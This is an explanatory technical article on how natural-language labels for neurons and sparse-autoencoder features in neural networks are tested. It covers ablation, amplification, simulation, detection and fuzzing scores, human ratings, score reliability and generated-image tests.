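# Causal tests of natural-language neuron labels by ablation, amplification and synthesized inputs

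## What a neuron label claims and how it can be tested

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. To find out, researchers often examine one small part of the network at a time, such as a neuron, and give it a short description in ordinary language, such as "dogs" or "years". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) lists safety assessments, bias detection and model editing among the possible uses of such labels. Each use needs the label to be right about something specific. For example, an engineer who deletes the "years" neuron to make a model forget dates needs the model to rely on that neuron when it handles dates. It isn't enough for the neuron to become active when a date appears.

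### Units, activations and outputs

A unit is a single component of a network that can be labeled, and its activation is its numerical value for a given input. The most familiar unit is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero.

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values as input, and its last layer produces one score per category. The category with the highest score is the answer. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide a small filter across the whole picture. The filter's responses form a map, or channel, which researchers usually reduce to one number, such as its average. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of this research, uses "neuron" for both units in ordinary layers and elements of these maps.

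A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives the standard description of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Each token enters a shared channel, the residual stream, as a list of numbers. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which hold most of the neurons that researchers label, read the stream and add their results to it. The model converts the final stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. An MLP neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed set of outgoing weights, so a higher activation pushes the stream further in one direction. The effect of that push on the output depends on the model's later computations. The models that Li and Subramani studied each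 have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

### How people and language models write labels

The oldest way to label a neuron is to run many inputs through the network, sort them by that neuron's activation, and look at the top of the list. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes a study in which researchers took the 20 five-word snippets that activated each neuron most and named the common concept by hand. This is slow, and two people may name the same list differently.

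In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. They graded the labels by simulation scoring, which measures how well a language model can predict a neuron's activations from the label alone. The labeling method has changed little since. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) passed 1.7 million sentences through a small model, kept the 16 contexts that activated each unit most, marked the activating token, and asked GPT5-mini for a short description beginning "This neuron captures...". This produced 36,864 labels, each based on the inputs that activate the unit.

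A few newer pipelines also use the network's output. *ADAG* (2026) uses separate prompts for the text that activates a neuron and for the continuations the neuron contributes to. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives the describing model the network's top three predictions before and after a group of neurons is removed, so the label already reflects an experiment on the network.

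### Neurons with several meanings

A list of a neuron's top inputs may not show everything that activates it. If years activate a neuron strongly and street addresses activate it moderately, the top 16 contexts may contain only years. Räuker and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when several unrelated features activate it, and warn that interpretations of such neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present a formal theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network's internals. They conclude that individual neurons are not sufficient as units of analysis.

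The usual remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it in two steps, where x is the layer's list of activations:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, produces the long sparse list z, in which the function σ keeps most entries at zero. The second line, the decoder, turns z into x̂, an approximation of x. Each entry z_j is the activation of one sparse-autoencoder feature, and column j of W_dec is that feature's direction, which is a pattern spread over many neurons. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, but this is not guaranteed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also cautions that the features may not cover everything the layer represents. Features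 get their labels in the same way as neurons (the 36,864 labels above belong to features), and those labels need the same tests.

### Three claims in one label

Suppose a neuron has the label "years". Someone who relies on that label may have any of three claims in mind.

The input claim is that the neuron activates when a year is present and not otherwise. Huang and colleagues make this precise by treating the label as a set of strings, such as "2000" to "2003", and checking that the activation is above zero for those strings and for no others, such as "pizza" or "$5.75". GPT-4 labeled one GPT-2 XL neuron "years, specifically four-digit years". The neuron activated on 1959 in a sentence about Castro taking power, but not on 2003 in another sentence. It also activated in a sentence with no year in it, about revamping a website.

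The necessity claim is that the network handles years worse without the neuron. Räuker and colleagues give an example from image models, where removing a neuron that robustly and uniquely detects dogs should hurt the classification of dogs. Removing a neuron labeled "years" should make a language model complete "The year after 2023 is" less reliably but leave its completion of "The capital of Canada is" unchanged.

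The output claim is that raising the neuron's activation makes the model write years. If so, when the model is given a neutral opening such as "I think" and the neuron's activation is held high, the continuation should contain years.

A label can be right about what activates a neuron and wrong about how the neuron affects the model's output. When OpenAI released the GPT-2 labels, it acknowledged that a neuron that activates on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or might be counting sentences. Arad and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 model that activates on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Another feature promoted the word "hair" and led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair, yet its top activating tokens did not overlap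 with the hair words it promoted. Few features scored high on both input and output. A feature's inputs and outputs can also combine into a concept that neither shows alone. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that activates on competitive business text and promotes the concept of war, which makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

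Tests of necessity and tests of output can also give different results. Amplifying a neuron strongly enough might make a model write dates even if the model never relies on that neuron in ordinary use. A neuron that helps add one to a year could be necessary for the "year after" task without making the model more likely to mention years.

### Encoded information and used information

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) distinguishes information that a network encodes from information that it uses. For example, activations encode years if someone can tell from them whether a year is present. The network uses that information only if changing it changes the network's behavior.

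Activation data cannot show whether a neuron affects the network's output, however much is collected. Suppose a network has a neuron that activates on every year and on nothing else, and we set all of that neuron's outgoing weights to zero. Its activations on any fixed text stay the same, because they depend only on what comes before the neuron, but it no longer affects the output. The original and modified networks therefore produce identical activation records for this neuron, which give identical top-16 lists and, from the same labelling procedure, the same label.

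Antverg and Belinkov showed that a method that is better at finding neurons that carry information about an attribute can be worse at finding the neurons a model uses. They worked with a multilingual version of the language model BERT, which represents each word with 768 neurons per layer, and ranked those neurons by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. To test each ranking, they first trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to recover the attribute from the top-ranked neurons. Then they altered those neurons inside the model and looked at the word it predicted. The ranking that did best with small sets of neurons in the probing test fell behind in the second test. A crude ranking by difference in average activation usually did worse in the probing test but was the most effective at finding neurons that the model used. The experiment does not measure how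 often natural-language labels fail, because it tested groups of neurons against grammatical categories and used no such labels.

### The interventions

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, and M(x; a ← v) is the network's output on x when the experimenter sets that activation to v and lets the rest of the computation run. Most of the tests differ only in the choice of v.

| Intervention | Value given to the unit | Claim it mainly tests |
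|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | v = 0 | necessity |
| Mean ablation | v = average of a over a dataset D | necessity |
| Resample ablation | v = a(x′), with x′ an unrelated input | necessity |
| Addition | v = a(x) + δ | output |
| Clamping | v = m, a fixed high value | output |
| Interchange intervention | v = a(s), with s a source input chosen for a predicted result | necessity and output together |
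| Synthesized input | none: the experimenter changes x | input |

Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different information. Zero ablation is the simplest, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats an old objection that zero is an arbitrary value, and setting a neuron to a value it rarely takes can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Mean and resample ablation keep the activation closer to normal values and remove only the information that varies across the chosen dataset D. This matters for a label because, if every prompt in D contains a year, replacing the neuron's activation with its mean removes information about which year it is but not the information that a year is present. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling as the most principled choice, since the network produced every substituted value on a real input.

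A null result from zeroing is weak evidence that a network does not use a unit. When Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 50 neurons chosen for Spanish gender, 1% of the model's predictions went wrong, and none of those errors was the right word in the wrong gender. They then shifted the same number of neurons from the same ranking towards their average values for the other gender. Errors rose to 49%, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. The shifts were up to eight times the difference between the two genders' averages, so some of the contrast with zeroing may be due to their size.

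An amplification test requires choosing how much to increase a unit's activation. *TopK Language Models* (2025) labelled neurons by hand from their top tokens and added a constant to one neuron at every position in the text. Offsets between 5 and 30 worked best, and raising the "work" neuron produced markedly more text about work. For a sparse-autoencoder feature, the same operation adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the whole layer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead set the unit to a fixed value, chosen so that each unit they compare changes the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) multiplied the activation of one neuron, whose label concerned the word "is" in statements about state capitals, by factors from zero to two. In most examples, this scaling could change the model's top answer from the capital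 (Austin) to the state (Texas).

An interchange intervention works the same way as resample ablation, except that the experimenter picks the source input and predicts the result in advance. Huang and colleagues run the model on "The year after 2023 is" while the neuron holds the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron stores the year, the answer should change to 2001. This is a demanding test of a single neuron, because one that takes the same value for every year would leave the answer at 2024, even though "years" describes its inputs perfectly. A failed swap between two years is therefore evidence against the neuron storing the year, but is less informative about whether it detects years. Swapping in a value from a prompt with no year, such as one with "college" in the same slot, tests this weaker claim.

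Tests with synthesized inputs change the input and leave the network itself unchanged. The experimenter writes or generates inputs that fit the label, or edits the concept out of existing ones, and records the unit's activation. *LINE* (2026) uses an image generator to remove the labelled object from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene, then measures the unit again. Such an experiment can show that the object affects the unit's activation, but not whether that activation affects anything else in the network.

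### What a test needs

The experimenter has to name the behaviour before looking at the results, because almost any change to a network alters something, and a broad label like "years" can be made to fit many alterations afterwards. Huang and colleagues require a task that the model already solves perfectly, so that they do not mistake the model's own errors for effects of the swap. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied sparse-autoencoder features that respond to particular names in GPT-2 small, and defined in advance what would count as necessity, partial contribution and mere correlation. The results met the criteria for partial contribution. Removing a feature lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7 logits, but with fifteen such features removed at once the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. This kind of spare capacity complicates any ablation,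 as does self-repair, in which other components tend to make up for a missing one.

An intervention that damages the whole model will also damage its handling of years, so off-target effects need a separate measure. Antverg and Belinkov counted a change of tense as a success only if the verb itself stayed the same, so "makes" could become "made" but not "prepared". Li and Subramani use a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate the components found for it, minus the average it loses when they ablate the components found for other tasks. For sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, one of their two selection methods gave a gap of 0.7 percentage points, meaning that the components mattered about as much to other tasks as to the one they were found for. Sets of individual neurons were far more specific.

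Last comes a comparison with units chosen at random, since removing anything may do some harm. Li and Subramani build this into their measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without random units − accuracy without the chosen units) / accuracy of the intact model

The random set matches the chosen one in size and mix of component types. For amplification, Gur-Arieh and colleagues show a judging model a label and three batches of text, one written while they amplified the labelled unit and two written while they amplified random ones. If the label were worthless, the judge would pick the right batch about a third of the time. Random units can be too weak a baseline, because many are inactive on the test inputs and removing them changes nothing. Huang and colleagues add a stronger baseline of neurons chosen solely because their activations track the concept in the test inputs. If the neurons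 chosen by the label do worse than these, the label is a less useful guide to where to intervene than the raw activations.

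## Correlational label scores and human ratings

Most published labels come with a score, which usually measures how accurately a language model can use the label to predict when the unit activates. Sometimes people judge the label instead. Neither procedure changes anything inside the network, so both can support at most the input claim, that the label describes what activates the unit. Even that claim is hard to establish with a test built mostly from the unit's own top-activating inputs, because such a test cannot show how often the concept appears without activating the unit.

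### Simulation scoring

The simulation score comes from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL project. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a class on the subject, set out the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and recorded the neuron's activation on every token. After GPT-4 had written a label from excerpts with very high activations, it acted as a simulator in a separate step: it received the label and some new excerpts, without the activations, and predicted an activation for each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

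r = Σ (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (p_t − p̄)² )

Here a_t is the real activation on token t, p_t is the predicted one, the bars mark averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all the excerpts. r is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions unrelated to the real activations. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale. Tokens with very high activations lie furthest from the average, so they determine most of the result.

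Neurons are inactive on most text, so a purely random sample would often contain no activations to predict. The usual sample therefore combines five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Even on these more favorable samples, the average neuron in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL scored only 0.147. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, or roughly one in 180. OpenAI remarked that most of its best-explained neurons are not very interesting.

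In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 was both the explainer, which wrote the labels, and the simulator, which predicted activations from them. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) recommends using separate models, because if the explainer and simulator share a misunderstanding, a label can score highly even though people would read it differently. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI confirmed that people preferred the higher-scoring labels, which makes it unlikely that the explainer and simulator shared a meaning that people would not recognize.

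### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator must make a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced less compute-intensive scores for sparse-autoencoder features. They reasoned that a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a good label should above all separate the passages that activate it from those that don't.

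In detection, a judging model sees the label and five short passages in random order, and answers yes or no to whether each passage fits the label. It does not have to identify which word activated the feature. One of the example prompts uses a label about American football positions, specifically the tight end. A passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a yes, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a no.

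Fuzzing uses similar passages but puts markers around some tokens, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the label. In the genuine examples, the markers surround tokens that activated the feature. One of the false examples is a sentence about offensive line coaches with markers around "about" and "men". The correct answer is no because, although the sentence is about football, the marked words are not football positions.

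A label can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the judge readily accepted a marked "is", but 0.43 on detection, because nearly any passage contains such a verb and the label doesn't indicate which passages activate the feature. Another feature's label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to recognise a marked link, whereas the simulator had to pick out the active parts of the address. Across 800 labels, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but the correlation between simulation and detection was only 0.44.

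### Agreement with human raters

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgement. Raters saw a label with one passage at a time and chose one of four options, ranging from the label being unrelated to the text to it describing the activation of the tokens. The study covered 700 passages and 81 labels, and each label's human score was its average rating over at least five passages.

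| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

The last two tests take less compute. Surprisal measures whether the label makes a passage easier for a language model to predict, and embedding measures whether the label and passage have similar numerical representations. With only 81 labels, the order of the top three is uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.69 is roughly 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the next two figures.

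The raters' task also had limits that affect how the correlations can be interpreted. None of the four options covers a passage where the label predicts activity but the feature is inactive, so a label that is far too broad could still get the top rating. The task didn't involve the model's output either. A correlation of 0.69 supports using fuzzing as a cheap substitute for a person who reads passages next to a label, but it doesn't show that fuzzing would catch errors that person would miss.

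### How a half-wrong label gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues show with a small calculation how easily a simulation score can miss such an error. Take a neuron that activates on "2000" and on nothing else, and give it the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is false. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", where the label is right. Only an excerpt with "2001" in it can expose the mistake, and if a fraction n of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of meeting at least one among five random excerpts is

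1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

When n is 1%, this comes to 4.9%. The other 95% of the time, the half-wrong label can score a perfect 1. The calculation is slightly too pessimistic, because a text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001 too, so the top excerpts could reveal the error. But 1% is also a high estimate for any particular string. A 95% chance of catching an error requires about 300 random excerpts if the error appears in 1% of them, and about 30,000 if it appears in one in 10,000.

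Detection and fuzzing include more silent passages, but choosing them at random causes the same problem. Suppose a feature activates on 1% of passages, and its label fits those and an equal number of others. A judge that applies the label perfectly accepts every activating passage and about one in 99 of the silent ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is 0.995, even though the feature is silent on half of the passages that fit the label. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which is worse for rarer features, and note that most of theirs are active on less than 0.1% of the data. They suggest using silent passages that activate features with similar directions, so that the judge has to make fine distinctions.

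EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo pipeline, gives a more natural example, a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Precision and recall distinguish these errors. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. The broad label has high recall but low precision, and simulation scoring favours it.

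*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to test the metrics themselves. Its starting example has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron activates on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
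| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates only on pets, and on all of them, the labels "pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet" and "dog" have the same precision. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. Of the three labels, only "pet" gets a score of 1.

In the most common design for human ratings, people see a neuron's top-activating images and judge whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this measures only recall, so both "animal" and "thing" would score perfectly for a neuron that responds to pets.

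The missing-labels test randomly erases half of the positive entries from the correct record of which inputs contain a concept, which mimics a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds false positives to mimic a label that is too general. A usable metric should give a clearly lower score after either change, though passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Only five of the 18 metrics passed both: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall failed, as did the popular AUC measure and the difference in mean activation between inputs with and without the concept.

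Pearson correlation passed the tests run by Oikarinen and colleagues, but it failed when they computed it on a sample of top-activating and random excerpts. So the formula behind simulation scoring is sound enough, and the problem is the choice of excerpts.

The choice of passages also affects the label itself. When Paulo and colleagues' explainer was given only the top passages for one feature, it wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activations produced a wider label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. On held-out passages from the whole range, the narrow label scored 0.74 for detection and the wide one 0.93. A test on only top passages would not have revealed the narrow label's fault. Full-range sampling doesn't always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, it led the explainer to write a vague label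 about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

### Human ratings beyond the top inputs

One remedy is to have people rate images from the whole range of a neuron's activations. This could change the verdict on a label. Oikarinen and Weng show that one neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. But having people check a single label against 50,000 images costs about $600, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

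They cut the cost of ratings in two ways. First, an image-and-text model called SigLIP guessed which images contained the concept, so that raters mostly saw images likely to affect the correlation. A weighting step then corrected for the uneven sampling. Second, they combined the ratings using Bayes' rule, which treats each answer as evidence that could be wrong. Raters had an estimated error rate of 23%. At that rate, if errors are independent and a concept appears in 1% of randomly chosen images, three raters who agree that it is present are right only about 27% of the time.

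The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, with labels from five methods. For every label, three people rated each of 180 images. The best method reached a correlation of only about 0.2 between its labels and the neurons' activations. The research group that ran the study also designed this method to fit the whole activation range, so its lead may partly reflect the choice of metric. The low correlation is the more important result. It applies to short labels on later-layer neurons in two classifiers, where a single concept may be too little to describe what a neuron does. MAIA and DnD, which rely on large language models, did no better than simpler methods. The researchers attributed this partly to labels that were too specific because the methods focused on the images that activated each neuron most.

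### Scoring without reading the label

A score is supposed to measure what the label contributes, so one control is to test how well one can do without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) applied this control in October 2026 to data from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels and test results for sparse-autoencoder features. The sample covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 fuzzing runs.

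Neuronpedia's software cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the token with the strongest activation is nearly always the ninth, and it is nearly always marked. In passages where the feature is silent, the ninth token is almost never marked. Chen's rule is to answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, regardless of the words. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the labels.

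The stored runs don't include the markers' positions, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version was used. If the markers in silent passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is no longer clearly better than the language models. Silent passages carry 3.6 markers on average and activating ones 1.9. A simpler rule that only counts markers reached 0.969 without any assumption about their positions.

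OpenAI's simulation data has a different shortcut, because its files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. Chen predicted activity on every token of the first five excerpts and none on the rest. Over 400 neurons this gave an average correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts and so could not have exploited it. The comparison is still awkward for the score, because the rule contains no information about which token activates the neuron. Chen explains how this can happen by splitting the correlation into two parts:

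r = r_w · √(1 − η_a²) · √(1 − η_p²) + r_b · η_a · η_p

The first part comes from ranking tokens correctly within an excerpt, and r_w is the correlation within excerpts. The second comes from predicting which excerpts are more active overall, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' average real and predicted activations. η_a² and η_p² are the shares of the variation in real and predicted activations that lie between excerpts. A predictor that assigns every token its excerpt's true average activation scores exactly η_a, which averaged 0.288 on these neurons. A simulation score of 0.2 could therefore come from a label that identifies the right tokens or from one that only suggests the right topic.

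These results do not prove that language models rely on the ninth-token cue when they score labels. In the 16 stored examples per judge where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, the judges rarely followed it, but 16 is too few to settle the matter. Chen also found no evidence that the cue changes which features score highest. With a commercial model called Jev as the simulator, scores on Neuronpedia's centred passages and on passages cut at random points ranked 49 features similarly (a rank correlation of 0.73). The absolute level of a stored score is less trustworthy than the ranking, because the average fell from 0.478 on the centred passages to 0.331 on the randomly cut ones, although the two sets also differed in length and composition.

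### Changing the text

A label that passes a fair test on one collection of text can also be wrong for another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's or Eric Clapton's. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Among sentences from novels, they described characters producing a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list looks like good evidence for a label, but the three labels are unrelated.

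Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron and which were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons and in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Across four datasets, the neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. The annotators found patterns at a similar rate for arbitrary mixtures of neurons, in 27 of 33 sets, although there was no reason to think those mixtures were meaningful.

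Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ from one dataset to the next. A coherent list of top inputs is therefore weak evidence that a neuron detects what the inputs share. Testing the label on new sentences from the same source might not reveal the error, because the new top sentences would probably come from the same neighbourhood. The experiment used one older model and one activation per sentence, and the problem may be smaller in other networks. The researchers recommend testing on several datasets, which takes little extra work.

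A July 2026 study measured how far this sort of choice moves the scores themselves. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 sparse-autoencoder features per experiment in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels, one at a time. For each they computed an intraclass correlation:

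ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value near 1 means a feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means the score mostly reflects the procedure. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
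| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model writing the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Paraphrase of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

(Pythia-160M first, Apertus-8B second.)

The second row is the most damaging, because a new random draw from the same text should change very little. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random lists would. Average scores don't show this instability. Mean detection on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different text collections. Together, the four choices explained more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did, on every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone explained 59% of the variation, and the design explained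 less than 7%.

Some of the low ICC values can be explained without faulting the scores. A feature for programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub, and an ICC also falls when all the features have similar scores. Neither explains much of fuzzing's instability, which appeared even when only the wording of the label changed. Fuzzing was also the score that agreed best with Paulo and colleagues' raters. The two results are compatible, since the raters judged labels from one pipeline and the ICC measures how consistent scores are across pipelines, but they make it hard to recommend fuzzing on its own. Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable overall, but they studied only reliability, and a perfectly repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing.

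### What a high score establishes

Labels carry information about activations. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median label scored about 0.76 on fuzzing, while labels assigned at random scored 0.51. Chen's comparison using passages cut at random points is cleaner because it removes the position shortcut. On those passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 after Chen shuffled the labels among the features. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

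A high score with a control like this supports a limited version of the input claim, which is that on text like the test text, the unit's stronger activations tend to coincide with the labelled concept, and the label predicts them much better than another unit's label would. For a neuron labelled "years", this is good reason to believe that the neuron responds to years rather than colours, but not that it responds to every year, only to years, or in the same way on other kinds of text. On sentences that Huang and colleagues constructed to check this, labels with simulation scores of 0.8 or more reached an average F1 of only 0.56.

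Even a perfect score or rating would be no evidence for the necessity claim, since neither would change if someone set the neuron's outgoing weights to zero. Real networks also show a mismatch between the inputs that labels describe and the inputs where a unit matters. Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every image in a validation set of 50,000. The 15 images that activated a channel most, which are the only ones that one popular labelling method uses, accounted for 0.26% of the channel's total effect on average, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. Each of the 15 mattered about nine times as much as a typical image. The total adds up the size of every change, helpful or harmful, so it includes many small disturbances that may have little to do with the channel's function.

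A label can correctly describe a unit's effect on the model's output even when the unit scores badly. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to write words associated with reputation. They could find no simple description of the inputs that activate it, and its detection score was 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. This is one reason they added a separate score for the effects of interventions. Keeping only features with high detection scores would have discarded this feature and its correct output label.

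## Tests with synthesized and edited inputs

Random excerpts rarely expose a label's errors, so it is quicker to construct inputs that test the label. To check whether a neuron labelled "years" responds to 2003, an experimenter can write a sentence containing 2003 and record the activation. Inputs built to fit the label can include cases that the labeller never saw, and the experimenter can measure the label's precision directly from the neuron's responses to them.

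### New inputs and edited inputs

Suppose a neuron in a scene classifier has the label "volcano". An experimenter can generate 50 pictures of volcanoes and compare the neuron's activations on them and on ordinary photographs. If the activations are much higher on the volcano pictures, something in those pictures activates the neuron, but it could be smoke, a cone-shaped mountain or a red sky. These tend to appear with volcanoes in both generated and real pictures.

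Editing a photograph can separate the effect of the volcano from that of its surroundings. The experimenter takes a photograph x, makes a copy x′ that lacks only the volcano, and computes the difference in activation, a(x) − a(x′). Everything else is the same in both pictures, so a large difference must come from the volcano. This is stronger evidence than a new picture provides, but it covers only the photographs that the experimenter edits. It also doesn't show what else activates the neuron. A neuron that responds to both volcanoes and steam trains would pass the test whether its label was "volcanoes" or "steam trains".

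Both kinds of test examine what activates the neuron, but they don't show how the neuron affects the rest of the network. Removing a volcano from a photograph changes the activations of many units at once, so if the classifier then stops predicting "volcano", the change could have come through any of them.

### Generated images

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned the generated-picture test into a standard procedure for image networks. They give the label to an image generator as a prompt, usually for 50 pictures, and record the neuron's activation on each one. They then run the network on a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images for the dataset that the network learned from. Two scores compare the activations:

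AUC = (pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more) / (all pairs of one generated and one control image)

MAD = (average on generated images − average on control images) / standard deviation on control images

An AUC of 1 means that every generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than every control photograph does, and a meaningless label would score 0.5. The mean activation difference (MAD) measures how far apart the neuron's average activations are on the two sets of images.

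The procedure works well on neurons whose correct label is known. In a classifier's last layer, each neuron gives the score for one category, so the category's name is the correct label. For 50 such neurons in each of four classifiers, correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen labels. Generated pictures activated these neurons more than real photographs of the same category did, but the difference was small compared with the spread. These results are weaker evidence that the procedure works on hidden neurons, because training pushes last-layer neurons to respond to the category in any form, while hidden neurons may respond to textures or lighting that a generator reproduces less faithfully.

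Kopf and colleagues then scored labels for 50 hidden neurons from the second-to-last layer of each network. MILAN writes a free description of the images that activate a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect uses an image-and-text model to choose from a long list of words, and INVERT chooses among the dataset's own categories. ImageNet contains photographs of objects, and Places365 contains photographs of scenes.

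| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

(Average AUC.)

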